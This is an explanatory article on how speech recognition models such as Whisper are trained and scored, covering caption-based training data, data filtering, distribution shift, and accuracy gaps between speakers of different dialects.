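# Robustness of speech recognition models to audio unlike their training data

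## How speech recognition models are trained and scored

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. People use it to caption videos, take minutes of meetings, write up medical consultations and talk to voice assistants. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, which learn the task from recordings paired with transcripts.

The most studied speech recognition models are the Whisper family, which OpenAI first released in September 2022 after training on 680,000 hours of captioned audio from the web. Whisper accurately transcribes many kinds of recording that it wasn't tuned for, but it also sometimes outputs fluent sentences that nobody spoke, which researchers call hallucinated transcripts. Both findings are relevant to robustness, which is how well a model maintains its accuracy on out-of-distribution audio, meaning audio of a kind that is rare in or absent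 from its training data.

### From waveform to text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper processes a recording. The recording starts as a waveform, a long list of sound-pressure measurements, which the software resamples to 16,000 a second, or 480,000 for a 30-second clip. The software then computes a spectrogram, a grid of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Every 10 milliseconds it analyses a 25-millisecond window and records the energy in 80 bands, so the 30-second clip becomes a grid 3,000 columns wide and 80 rows high.

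The encoder turns this grid into a more useful description of the sound. Two small filtering layers first halve the number of time steps to 1,500, one for every 20 milliseconds. A stack of Transformer layers, the kind used in most language models, then lets each time step draw on information from all the others. The encoder outputs a list of numbers for each time step, which the model has yet to turn into words.

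The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the encoder's output and the text so far. The probability of a whole transcript y₁ … yₙ for audio X is therefore a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, X)

The software can take the most probable token each time, but according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025), it more often keeps several candidate transcripts going, a method called beam search. Every factor in the product depends on both the sound and the preceding text. After "bread and peanut", the word "butter" is likely from the text alone, so a mumbled "butter" will probably still be transcribed correctly. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional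 language model". To encourage its use of text, they sometimes added the preceding segment's transcript to its input during training.

Some tokens represent settings instead of words. Whisper's output begins with a start marker, followed by a token for one of 99 languages, a token for the task (transcription, or translation into English), and optionally a token that turns timestamps off. The output finishes with an end marker. OpenAI trained Whisper to predict a no-speech token for segments without speech, and at run time Whisper uses that token's probability to detect whether a segment contains speech. OpenAI kept segments without speech in the training data for this purpose, but sampled them at a reduced rate.

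The window is fixed at 30 seconds, so the software processes longer recordings in pieces. When a phrase runs past the end of a window, the model outputs only the phrase's start time, and the next window begins there. A wrong timestamp can cause the software to skip or repeat audio.

During training, the caption for each audio segment supplies the correct tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make each correct token more probable, given the audio and the tokens before it. This is called weak supervision because nobody made or checked the web captions for training.

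OpenAI has kept the basic design through every release of Whisper:

| Model | Release | Parameters | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, base, small, medium, large | September 2022 | 39, 74, 244, 769 and 1,550 million | One design at five sizes |
| Large-v2 | December 2022 | 1,550 million | 2.5 times as many passes over the data, with random distortions to limit overfitting |
| Large-v3 | November 2023 | 1,550 million | 128 frequency bands instead of 80; a token for Cantonese |
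| Large-v3-turbo | October 2024 | 809 million | 4 decoder layers instead of 32 |

The details of large-v3 come from NVIDIA, which distributes a copy of it. Hugging Face's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* page lists more than 5 million hours of labelled training audio and describes the turbo model as much faster, with a minor loss of quality. OpenAI claimed it was eight times faster than the large model, as Willison noted in *Whisper large-v3-turbo model* on the day of release.

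### Models that can output a blank

Tabrej and colleagues explain the main alternative to Whisper's design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A CTC model has an encoder but no decoder like Whisper's. It labels each time step, or frame, with a letter (or other text unit) or a special "blank". The software then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, the frame labels CC-A-TT become CAT. The model computes all the labels in parallel, which makes it fast. Given the audio, no label depends on any other, so the model learns little about which words tend to follow which. Engineers often add a separate language model to make up for this.

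Transducer models keep the blank label and also use the earlier labels to predict the next one. A small network processes the labels so far, and a second network combines its output with the current audio frame. If the result is a blank, the model moves to the next frame. If it is a letter or word piece, the model adds it to the transcript and stays on the same frame. Because a transducer needs only the current frame and the earlier labels, it suits live captioning.

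A more recent design joins an audio encoder to a large language model, which serves as the decoder. The language model writes token by token, as Whisper's decoder does. But developers have already trained it on large amounts of text, and it can work as a text model on its own (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*).

These differences matter when a recording holds no words. The correct transcript of 30 seconds of a humming fridge, for example, is empty. A CTC model gets this right by labelling every frame blank, a label it also uses constantly in ordinary speech. If it wrongly outputs a letter in one frame, that does not make a letter more likely in the next, so its errors should be fragments. An encoder-decoder model has to output its no-speech token or end marker immediately. If it outputs a word instead, that word becomes context for the next, and the decoder has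 learnt from many captions how sentences continue. Transducers fall in between because they have a blank label but also condition on earlier text. A large language model used as a decoder has had the most training in continuing text.

This argument is based on the models' design, and it has gaps. Adding a language model to a CTC system restores some of the bias towards fluent text, and an encoder-decoder model trained on enough wordless audio might rarely make errors on it. Only tests on wordless audio can show how large the difference is in practice.

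### Word error rate

The standard score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER). A scorer lines up the model's output with a reference transcript, normally one that a person has verified, and finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives the usual formula:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words (in the reference but missing from the output), I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference.

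Suppose the speaker in the sandwich recording says "pick the bread and peanut butter" and the model outputs "take the bread and add butter". "Take" replaces "pick" and "add" replaces "peanut". No words are missing or added, so the WER is 2/6, or 33%. WER counts both errors equally, although replacing "pick" hardly changes the instruction and replacing "peanut" loses an ingredient.

The formula handles invented text awkwardly. WER can exceed 100%. If the speaker says "thank you" and the model outputs "thank you for watching this video", four insertions over two reference words give a WER of 200%. In a long recording, however, an invented sentence barely changes the score. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, so ten invented words add only about 0.1 percentage points, the same as ten scattered single-word errors. When the correct transcript is empty, N is zero and WER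 is undefined, so researchers who study silence or noise need another measure.

Before counting errors, scorers normalise both texts, which means rewriting them in a common format. Otherwise, WER would include differences that no reader cares about. If the reference has "Okay, zero chance" and the output has "okay 0 chance", a naive count gives two errors in three words. Srivastav and colleagues use a normaliser that closely follows Whisper's. It removes punctuation, lowercases the text, turns "zero" into "0", standardises spelling and deletes fillers such as "um", so the two texts in this example would match.

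Radford and colleagues found that their normaliser cut WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the reference, such as a space inside contractions. They developed it by looking for harmless differences from the reference that had been counted as Whisper's errors, and they warned that it might therefore favour Whisper's transcription style. The reference transcripts can be wrong too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, corrected the references of two public datasets by hand for the second version of its benchmark and dropped a third because its transcripts contained too many errors to repair.

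Rankings differ in such choices and in the recordings they use, so their WER figures cannot be compared directly. Whisper large-v3 averages 7.44% in the results of Srivastav and colleagues. The same model scored 4.2% in the Artificial Analysis ranking of early 2026, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*.

### Testing on datasets the model did not train on

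For years researchers trained and tested speech models on separate parts of the same corpus, usually LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Radford and colleagues recount that in 2015 Deep Speech 2 reached a WER of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's clean test set, against 5.8% for human transcribers, and its developers suspected that little room for improvement remained on clean read speech. By 2021 the best result was 1.4%. But models trained on LibriSpeech still made far more errors than people did on other recordings.

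Radford and colleagues suspect that much of this gap arises because the same test measures different abilities in people and machines. A human transcriber has usually had little or no practice on LibriSpeech, so the human score reflects general skill. The model has trained on hundreds of hours of audio from the same source, with the same reading style and transcription conventions, so part of its score reflects familiarity with them.

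Developers first pre-train models such as wav2vec 2.0 on recordings without transcripts, from which the models learn to describe sound. They then fine-tune the models on a labelled dataset, sometimes a very small one, and the models can still learn the quirks of that dataset at this stage.

Zero-shot evaluation avoids this by testing a model on a dataset without training it on that dataset's training portion. OpenAI tested Whisper this way on many existing datasets. This puts a model at a disadvantage on format, because it has had no chance to learn how each dataset writes numbers or contractions. That is one reason OpenAI needed such thorough normalisation.

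A model tested zero-shot may still have been trained on similar recordings, or even on the test recordings themselves, if its training data covers a large part of the web. OpenAI compared transcripts to remove overlaps between its training data and TED-LIUM 3, a set of TED talks that it thought was the evaluation data most at risk. Srivastav and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out such overlap, and they use several datasets per ranking so that a suspiciously good score on one stands out. Artificial Analysis gave half the weight in its benchmark to about 250 minutes of recordings that it keeps private.

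### Models in use in December 2026

Srivastav and colleagues compared 86 models in results dated 27 March 2026. The results selected below are for short English recordings and show how the designs trade off accuracy and speed.

| Open model | Decoder | Average WER | Hours of audio per hour of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Transformer | 5.42% | 525 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Large language model | 5.52% | 280 |
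| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Large language model | 5.76% | 148 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Transducer | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Transformer | 7.44% | 146 |

Eight of the ten most accurate models in that ranking were open, and six of those eight used a large language model as the decoder. All the test sets consist of speech, so the ranking doesn't measure how these models handle sounds without speech, such as a fridge's hum.

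Comparisons of commercial services in late 2026 repeatedly include OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 and Microsoft's MAI Transcribe. Diario TI's *Microsoft lanza MAI Transcribe 2.5* reports that on 3 December Microsoft claimed a lead over the other three, based on its own figures and without independent validation. The Chinese company StepFun had the lowest score, 1.7%, in the September Artificial Analysis ranking for finished recordings, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). The ranking by Srivastav and colleagues lists no encoder or decoder type for its commercial entries, so arguments about blanks and decoders are hard to apply to them.

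Whisper is no longer near the top for accuracy, but as of December 2026 it is still widely used. About a third of the open models that Srivastav and colleagues list build on its encoder or architecture. Mixpeek, a vendor of media-processing tools, put downloads of the turbo model at 7.8 million a month in August; BarzanAI's *ASR*, a collection page on Hugging Face, showed about 2 million for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B in the same month. Download counts are only a rough guide to use, since they include automated downloads and miss copies people already have. OpenAI is moving customers off Whisper. On 26 February 2027 it will shut down its hosted version, whisper-1, and the GPT-4o transcription models that followed it, and it recommends GPT-Transcribe for recordings. The open weights remain available outside OpenAI's service. Cloudflare was offering the turbo model for rent in May 2026, according to its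 *whisper-large-v3-turbo* page, and Brown University's transcription service was running Whisper alongside Gemini and Qwen3-ASR in June, according to Brown CCV's *Comparing Speech-to-text Models*.

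## Web captions as training data

In *The People's Speech*, Galvez, Diamos and colleagues (2021) estimated that transcribing 100,000 hours of speech by hand would cost $5 million, or $50 an hour. They instead found 52,500 hours of recordings that already had subtitles and spent about $3,000, or six cents an hour, running software that matched the text to the sound. This lower cost is why developers train speech recognition models on captions. But people write captions to help viewers follow a video, and a caption can do that without recording every word.

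### How captions differ from transcripts

Ideally, a training label contains every word spoken in the audio and nothing else. Captions differ from this ideal in several ways, shown here with invented examples from a cooking video.

| Departure | Audio | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase and omission | "So, um, now you wanna take your, your bread" | Now take the bread. |
| Speaking notes | "Right, where did I put the knife?" | Step two: spread the peanut butter. |
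| Translation | "Ahora toma el pan" | Now take the bread. |
| Description | A knife scraping on toast | [spreading] |
| Misalignment | A knife scraping on toast | Now take the bread. (spoken five seconds earlier) |
| Machine-made caption | "Now take the bread" | now take the red |
| Credit and sign-off | Closing music | Subtitles by Anna. Thanks for watching! |

Galvez and colleagues found translations, descriptions, speaking notes and machine output among the subtitles on the Internet Archive, a free online library. *YODAS* (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024) reports that some YouTube captions mention laughter or music but leave out the dialogue. It also reports many long stretches in YouTube's automatic captions where the text doesn't match the sound, mostly because of music or background noise. *Loquacious Set* (Parcollet, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports emojis and messages to subscribers.

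Occasional mistakes in captions harm a model less than habits that many caption writers share. If a few captions have "red" where the speaker says "bread", the model can still learn the right word from the many others that have it, but if thousands of caption writers do the same wrong thing, the model learns to do it too. Radford and colleagues saw this with speakers' names. Many captions name the person talking, so early Whisper models added names to their transcripts. The names were plausible but almost always wrong, because 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is speaking. OpenAI stopped this by briefly training the models further on transcripts without speaker names. It is harder to establish whether other caption habits lead to hallucinated transcripts in the same way.

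Estimates of how much caption text is wrong vary widely. Galvez and colleagues had a professional retranscribe 100 random segments from their finished dataset. About 34% of the original transcripts were perfect, another 22% were good, and the remaining 44% had a higher error rate than the roughly 8% typical of people transcribing spontaneous speech. With only 100 segments, each share could be off by about ten percentage points. Parcollet and colleagues considered about 85% of the same dataset too unreliable for training or testing.

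### How OpenAI filtered Whisper's captions

OpenAI trained Whisper on the raw text of its web captions, including punctuation and capitals. Radford and colleagues argue that varied sound quality can make a model more robust but that varied transcript quality has no such benefit. They therefore filtered the transcripts in several steps:

1. They removed transcripts that looked machine-made. Many speech recognisers of the time wrote everything in one case, never used commas or didn't divide text into paragraphs. Earlier research had found that mixing human and machine text could make translation systems much worse.
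2. They compared languages. One program identified the language of the audio and another the language of the text. If the two differed, OpenAI discarded the pair, unless the text was in English. In that case it used the pair to train Whisper to translate into English.
3. They removed transcripts that were nearly identical to others, which also cut down on automatically generated text.
4. They cut the audio into 30-second segments and gave each segment the caption text that fell within its time span. They kept only a sample of the segments without speech.
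5. They trained a first model and measured its error rate on each source of training data. They then inspected sources by hand, starting with large ones that had high error rates, and removed the bad ones. Many of these had partial or misaligned transcripts, or machine-made captions that the first step had missed.

The resulting 680,000 hours included 117,000 hours of transcribed speech in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours of translation data. That leaves about 438,000 hours of English speech with English transcripts.

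The first step, filtering out machine-made captions, worked because those captions often lacked commas and capitals in 2022. Whisper writes both, so captions made with it would pass the same test. This makes collecting human-written captions from the web harder today than it was for OpenAI.

Step four depends on the captions' timestamps, so if a caption appears too early, its words can end up in the wrong segment. Radford and colleagues also don't explain how they decided that a segment contained no speech. If they relied on missing captions, they would have counted uncaptioned speech as silence and closing music captioned with a credit as speech.

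The final inspection can also miss faulty captions, because it relies on differences between the first model's output and the captions. If that model had already learned a common error, such as adding a sign-off over closing music, its output would match captions with the same error, and their source would look fine.

### The Welsh translation data

The language check in step two produced the best-documented error in Whisper's training data. According to its labels, the data contained 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations. This put Welsh fourth among languages for translation data, ahead of French, Spanish and Russian. Yet Whisper's translations from Welsh scored only 13 on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

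Radford and colleagues inspected the Welsh data and found that most of it was English audio with English captions. The language detector had mistaken the audio for Welsh, so the audio and captions appeared to be in different languages. OpenAI's software would normally have discarded such pairs, but it made an exception for English captions and used these as translation examples.

When one language is much more common than another, even a small error rate in language detection can add many mislabeled recordings to the rarer language's data. The data contained about 438,000 hours of audio that OpenAI's software had identified as English. If the software mistook 2% of all English audio for Welsh, it would add roughly 9,000 hours of English to the Welsh data. Genuine Welsh recordings with English captions are rare, so the mistakes would easily outnumber them.

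Welsh was an extreme case, but Radford and colleagues suspect that misidentified audio affected other languages too. The amount of training data in a language predicted Whisper's transcription accuracy (a squared correlation of 0.83) much better than its translation quality (0.24). Radford and colleagues attribute part of this difference to audio labeled with the wrong language in the translation data.

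Open datasets have similar problems. Parcollet and colleagues ran a language detector on 16,500 hours of YODAS audio with an English label and accepted only 9,200 hours as valid English. The few rejected clips they listened to were in other languages or unintelligible. In *Granary*, Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) could keep only about 20% of the YODAS audio labelled Bulgarian or Ukrainian, which they blame on inaccurate language labels.

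Welsh appears again in the newest and largest of these datasets. *YODAS v3* (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) lists about 25,000 hours each for Arabic and Welsh, ahead of Japanese with 21,000 and English with 17,000. The paper presents this spread of languages as evidence that its search method works. But the language labels came from the locale YouTube provides for each video, because there was too much audio to run a language detector on. Welsh has far fewer speakers than the other three languages, so mislabelled audio seems a likelier explanation than an abundance of Welsh video.

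### What open corpora show about captions

OpenAI found the Welsh error because it could listen to its own data. It has never released that data, so outside researchers study captions in collections they can access. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, built one such collection at the Allen Institute for AI and its partner universities to match the scale of Whisper's data.

| Corpus | Audio | Hours collected | Hours kept | Text |
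|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Speech (2021) | Internet Archive | 52,500 | 31,400 | Existing subtitles |
| YODAS (2024) | YouTube | 566,000 | 566,000 | Uploaded captions for 86,400 hours, automatic captions for 335,845, none for the rest |
| OLMoASR-Mix (2025) | Public internet | 3 million | 1 million | Existing transcripts |
| Granary (2025) | YouTube, European Parliament, audiobooks | 1.06 million | 643,000 | Mostly Whisper large-v3 output |
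| YODAS v3 (2026) | YouTube | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | Uploaded captions for 3.7%, automatic captions for the rest |

For the People's Speech, Galvez and colleagues did not trust the subtitles' timestamps, so they used forced alignment, which works out when each word of a known text occurs in the audio. An existing recogniser first made a rough transcript with a time for every word. The software cut this into chunks of about 15 seconds and searched the subtitles for the passage that best matched each chunk. It timed out on a file after 200 seconds, which happened with 10% of the data. The researchers then discarded any passage whose character error rate (CER, calculated like WER but on characters) against the rough transcript exceeded 50%. This lenient limit helps explain why so many imperfect transcripts remained. More than half of the source audio came from US government works, so the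 corpus is also less varied than its size suggests.

Li and colleagues trained one English model on 100,000 utterances with user-uploaded captions and another on 100,000 utterances with YouTube's automatic captions, after removing badly matched pairs from both sets. The first model had a character error rate of 14.9% and the second 32.3%. Deletions, where the model leaves out speech, accounted for the whole difference, at 7.5% and 26.6%, while substitutions were almost equal. Length may be part of the reason, since YouTube cuts its automatic captions into pieces of about three seconds, often in mid-sentence, while the uploaded ones average 5.6 seconds.

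OLMoASR provides the most detailed evidence on filtering. Ngo and colleagues kept Whisper's architecture and tokenizer and varied the training data. They cut 3 million hours of audio into segments and removed those whose audio or text wasn't English, which left a baseline of 2 million hours. They then trained their smallest model, with 39 million parameters, on differently filtered versions and averaged its WER over 14 test sets of short recordings.

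| Transcripts removed, besides non-English ones | Hours left | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,010,447 | 37.2% |
| Mostly upper case or mostly lower case | 1,367,506 | 32.4% |
| With repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 22.7% |
| With repeated lines, or mostly upper case | 1,139,722 | 21.9% |
| With repeated lines, or mostly upper or lower case | 944,106 | 22.6% |
| Too different from a machine transcript | 908,923 | 20.7% |

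A very simple filter, which removed any transcript containing a line identical to the one before it, lowered WER by 14.5 percentage points, one of the largest effects. Such repetition is common in machine-made captions and can misalign the text and audio. The test for upper and lower case, similar to one that OpenAI used for Whisper, helped much less. Once the transcripts with repeated lines were gone, removing lower-case transcripts as well made the model slightly worse, so Ngo and colleagues kept the lower-case ones.

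The last filter in the table compares each uploaded transcript with a machine transcript of the same audio. The researchers removed a whole transcript if the WER between the two exceeded 50% and a single segment if it exceeded 70%. Because the machine transcript is used only for comparison, it can contain many small errors and still reveal a caption that belongs to a different video. The finished tiny model, trained on data that had passed all the chosen filters, averaged 20.5%. This is only slightly better than the result with the comparison filter alone, which suggests that the filters catch many of the same bad transcripts. All these figures come from the smallest model, and bad captions may harm larger models less.

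Ngo and colleagues also published their settings for removing near-duplicates, a step that OpenAI covered in one sentence. Their software breaks each transcript into overlapping sequences of five tokens and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two transcripts count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. Let s be the number of sequences that the two transcripts share, divided by the number of different sequences in both together. Each fingerprint then matches with probability s, so the chance of marking the pair as duplicates is:

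1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 5% when s is 0.5, 77% when s is 0.75 and almost 100% when s is 0.9. The step removed 505,000 of 17 million transcripts, or 3%.

With the filtered data, the OLMoASR models came close to Whisper models of the same size. These are average WERs on the 14 sets of short recordings and on seven sets of long ones:

| Size | OLMoASR, short | Whisper, short | OLMoASR, long | Whisper, long |
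|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 20.5% | 20.1% | 15.6% | 16.6% |
| Base | 16.6% | 16.9% | 12.9% | 13.2% |
| Small | 13.8% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Medium | 12.8% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| Large | 12.6% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

The last row compares Whisper's first large version with the better-trained of two large OLMoASR models, the one trained on 680,000 hours of English. About two-thirds of the gap on long recordings comes from one test set of clips from *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*, on which OLMoASR had a WER of 10.0% and Whisper 5.3%. Whisper large-v3 is better still, with overall WERs of 11.7% on short recordings and 9.8% on long ones.

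These results make it unlikely that Whisper's accuracy depended on a special, undisclosed source of transcripts. Captions from the public internet and fairly simple filters are enough to achieve most of that accuracy. But the results don't show which caption errors remained in Whisper's data, or how either family of models handles music and silence.

### Labels written by other models

OpenAI removed machine-made transcripts from Whisper's first training set. Many developers now train one model on transcripts made by another. OpenAI itself used Whisper large-v2 to transcribe about 4 million of the 5 million hours of audio in large-v3's training set, according to the large-v3 model card.

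Granary, a project led by NVIDIA, applies the method to 25 European languages. Much of its audio already had captions, but Koluguri and colleagues found those unreliable and had Whisper large-v3 transcribe the recordings again. They ran Whisper twice, first to identify the language and then to write the transcript. A voice activity detector, which marks where people are speaking, kept Whisper from transcribing stretches without speech. For about 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, they instead used NVIDIA's Parakeet, which didn't need a second pass.

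Much of the remaining work was removing Whisper's mistakes. Koluguri and colleagues discarded transcripts with repeated word sequences or implausibly long words, and those with too many or too few characters for the length of the audio. They also listed phrases that Whisper often invents in each language. The French list includes "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada", a subtitling credit for Canada's public broadcaster. The lists also contain everyday phrases such as "Thank you very much", which are harder to filter because people do say them. The researchers' example of a good transcript, from a parliamentary debate, contains that phrase twice.

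The same example shows the opposite error. In MOSEL, an earlier dataset also transcribed by Whisper large-v3, the transcript stopped after "Thank you very much for your attention" and omitted the next speaker's words, including "our debate is closed". A model trained on such labels could learn to stop early. This error is hard to spot in the text because the remaining sentences read normally.

To test their filters, Koluguri and colleagues trained the same model separately on Granary's and MOSEL's labels for recordings of the European Parliament. For English, the average WER was 12.57% with 14,000 hours from Granary and 12.68% with 23,500 hours from MOSEL. On one Croatian test set, WER was 17.14% with 2,100 hours from Granary and 17.90% with 2,700 hours from MOSEL. The researchers summarise this as similar performance with about 50% less data, but the reductions in these tests were about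 40% for English and 22% for Croatian. Both sets of labels came from Whisper, so the comparison can't show what a model loses when it is trained on Whisper's labels instead of human ones.

Other researchers now use Granary as ordinary training data. *Which Data Matter?* (2026), a study of how to choose training recordings, acknowledges that machine labels may add some noise but argues that the dataset's size and variety help offset it. This argument is reasonable for random mistakes but less reassuring for those Whisper makes consistently, because adding more Whisper transcripts also adds more of the same mistakes.

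One way to reduce this risk is to use several recognisers and keep only the audio on which they agree. Salhab, Elghitany and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Arabic Speech Recognition Through Large-Scale Weakly Supervised Learning*, did this with about 30,000 hours of Arabic recordings. They cut the audio into pieces of at most five seconds, removed those with overlapping speakers and had several models transcribe the rest. They dropped any piece whose transcripts differed too much and, for each remaining piece, chose the transcript that needed the fewest total edits to match each of the others. They then discarded text to which a language model assigned too low a probability. About 15,000 hours remained.

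Salhab and colleagues initially used Whisper as one of the recognisers that labelled their training data, but removed it after the first round because it tended to hallucinate transcripts. They trained a CTC model on the labels, and it averaged a WER of 26.68% on six Arabic test sets, against 34.74% for the best open competitor and 36.86% for Whisper large-v3. So a model can beat one of the recognisers that helped to label its training data, but some of the improvement may come from the audio, since the company's private recordings covered many Arabic dialects.

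Agreement between recognisers is an imperfect test, because two recognisers trained on similar captions can make the same mistake, which the software will then accept. They are also most likely to disagree about noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents, so filtering by agreement tends to remove the difficult audio that a robust model needs to learn from.

Machine captions have probably improved since the first YODAS collection. Chen and colleagues report that users had uploaded captions for only 3.7% of the audio in YODAS v3, compared with 20% in the previous version, and they suggest that better automatic captions have reduced the need for manual ones. They trained models in seven languages, removing 0% to 30% of the data based on how well the text matched the audio. In every language except English, the model trained on unfiltered data did best. With the previous version, unfiltered data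 could make training fail, giving a WER above 100%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that YODAS v3 is usable without further cleaning. However, they had already removed recordings in the wrong language before the comparison, and they started from a model that could already transcribe speech. For six of the seven languages they had only about 100 hours each, so discarding up to 30% was a significant loss whatever the quality of the captions. They also tested the models on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, so the results can't show whether a model has learnt to write captions over music.

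## What counts as audio outside the training distribution

A speech recognition model's training distribution describes which sounds and words occur in its training pairs of audio and text, and how often they occur together. Researchers call it distribution shift when people later give the model recordings that follow a different distribution.

With X for the audio and Y for its correct transcript, the probability of a pair can be split in two ways:

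P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

The first split separates what people say from how it sounds. For a model trained on cooking videos, a lecture on brain surgery changes P(Y), because it contains words that rarely occur in those videos. A recipe read in a Glaswegian accent changes P(X | Y), because the words are ordinary but sound different. The second split separates how speech sounds from how people transcribe it. If the training captions leave out "um" and the test transcripts include it, P(Y | X) has changed even though the speech is the same. Normalising the text before scoring removes some of these differences.

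In practice it is easier to sort shifts by their cause:

| Kind of shift | Example | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recording conditions | A phone at the far end of a table, a two-way radio | The sound of the words |
| Speaker | A young child, a person with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) | The sound, and often the choice of words |
| Language or dialect | Jamaican Patois | The sound, the words and the spelling |
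| Subject vocabulary | Drug names in a medical consultation | The words |
| Form | An hour-long meeting, two people talking at once, a song | Length, timing and rhythm |
| Absence of speech | A humming fridge | The correct transcript is empty |

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes natural shifts like these from synthetic ones, in which someone deliberately alters a recording, for example by adding noise computed to make a model fail.

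### Cases the definition doesn't settle

Researchers can't tell whether a recording is out-of-distribution without knowing what the model was trained on, and those outside the company that built Whisper can only guess at its training data. They could compute a numerical distance between the training data and a test set only if they had both. Atwany and colleagues chose test sets that they thought the models had probably not seen, including court hearings, medical consultations and air traffic control. But some courts publish recordings and transcripts online, where a developer collecting captions could find them.

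Atwany and colleagues instead measured how much worse each model did on these sets than on LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection. That comparison measures a departure from the training data if the model was fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. But OpenAI tested Whisper on LibriSpeech zero-shot, so for Whisper it mainly compares clean audiobooks with harder recordings. A muffled recording is difficult for people too, so a high error rate alone can't show that the audio was unlike the model's training data.

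Silence is hard to classify. Whisper's training data included some segments without speech, so its errors on silence are not clearly failures on unfamiliar audio. If Whisper outputs a sentence for a humming fridge, it may have trained on too few such segments, or on plenty of them paired with the wrong text, such as a subtitling credit over closing music. Training on more recordings of the same sort would help in the first case but make the error worse in the second.

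Whether a recording counts as familiar also depends on which features are compared. Cooking videos are common on the web, but cooks with the accent of an Nkore speaker from Uganda are rare there, so a video of one is in-distribution by type but out-of-distribution by speaker. A recording can also combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. For example, a training set might contain plenty of kitchen noise and plenty of Ugandan English but no Ugandan English recorded in a noisy kitchen. Nobody has a complete list of the features that affect a model's performance, so "in-distribution" can only mean similar to the training data in the features that somebody has checked.

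The most useful studies change one feature of the audio and hold the others as constant as possible, or train the same model with and without a particular type of recording.

### Dialects and accents

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of differences between speakers, predates Whisper. It tested the commercial systems that Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft then offered, using interviews with 73 Black speakers from North Carolina, Washington, D.C., and Rochester, New York, and 42 white speakers from two places in California. The test set had 2,141 clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip.

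The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was proportionally similar for all five systems, from Microsoft's, the most accurate (27% and 15%), to Apple's, the least accurate (45% and 23%). The researchers considered a transcript unusable if more than half its words were wrong, which was true for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

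Koenecke and colleagues then tested whether the systems had trouble with the words or with the sound, which corresponds to the split between P(Y) and P(X | Y). Vocabulary was not the problem. The transcripts from Google's system, for example, contained somewhere at least 98.7% of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that white speakers used. To check whether grammar was the problem, the researchers used language models to compute perplexity, which is lower when text is easier to predict. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gave "he a pastor", a normal sentence in African American Vernacular English, a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". Over all the clips, however, the Black speakers' words were easier to predict (45 against 55), probably because they used fewer different words.

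The remaining possible explanation was the sound of the speech. The researchers found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said word for word. Averaged over the five systems, WER on these phrases was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers.

Identical phrases still don't isolate dialect, since the two groups came from different regions and different recording projects. The interviews in Princeville, North Carolina, were even on cassette tape. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the Black speakers with each other. A linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English in 150 clips and divided by the number of words:

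| Place | Dialect features per word | Median WER |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, D.C. | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester | 0.047 | 20% |

Rochester's figure is close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. Interviewers recorded the Washington and Rochester speakers digitally in the same year, so old tape can't explain the difference between those two cities. Only 13 speakers came from Rochester, so its figure may not be typical.

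Later research suggests that grammar does cause some errors. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites work in which systems failed to recognise the habitual "be" of African American English, as in "she be working" (she works regularly). It also cites a study of four groups in the Pacific Northwest that found errors were lowest for white speakers, followed by speakers of African American English, Yakama English (from a Native American nation in Washington State) and Chicano English.

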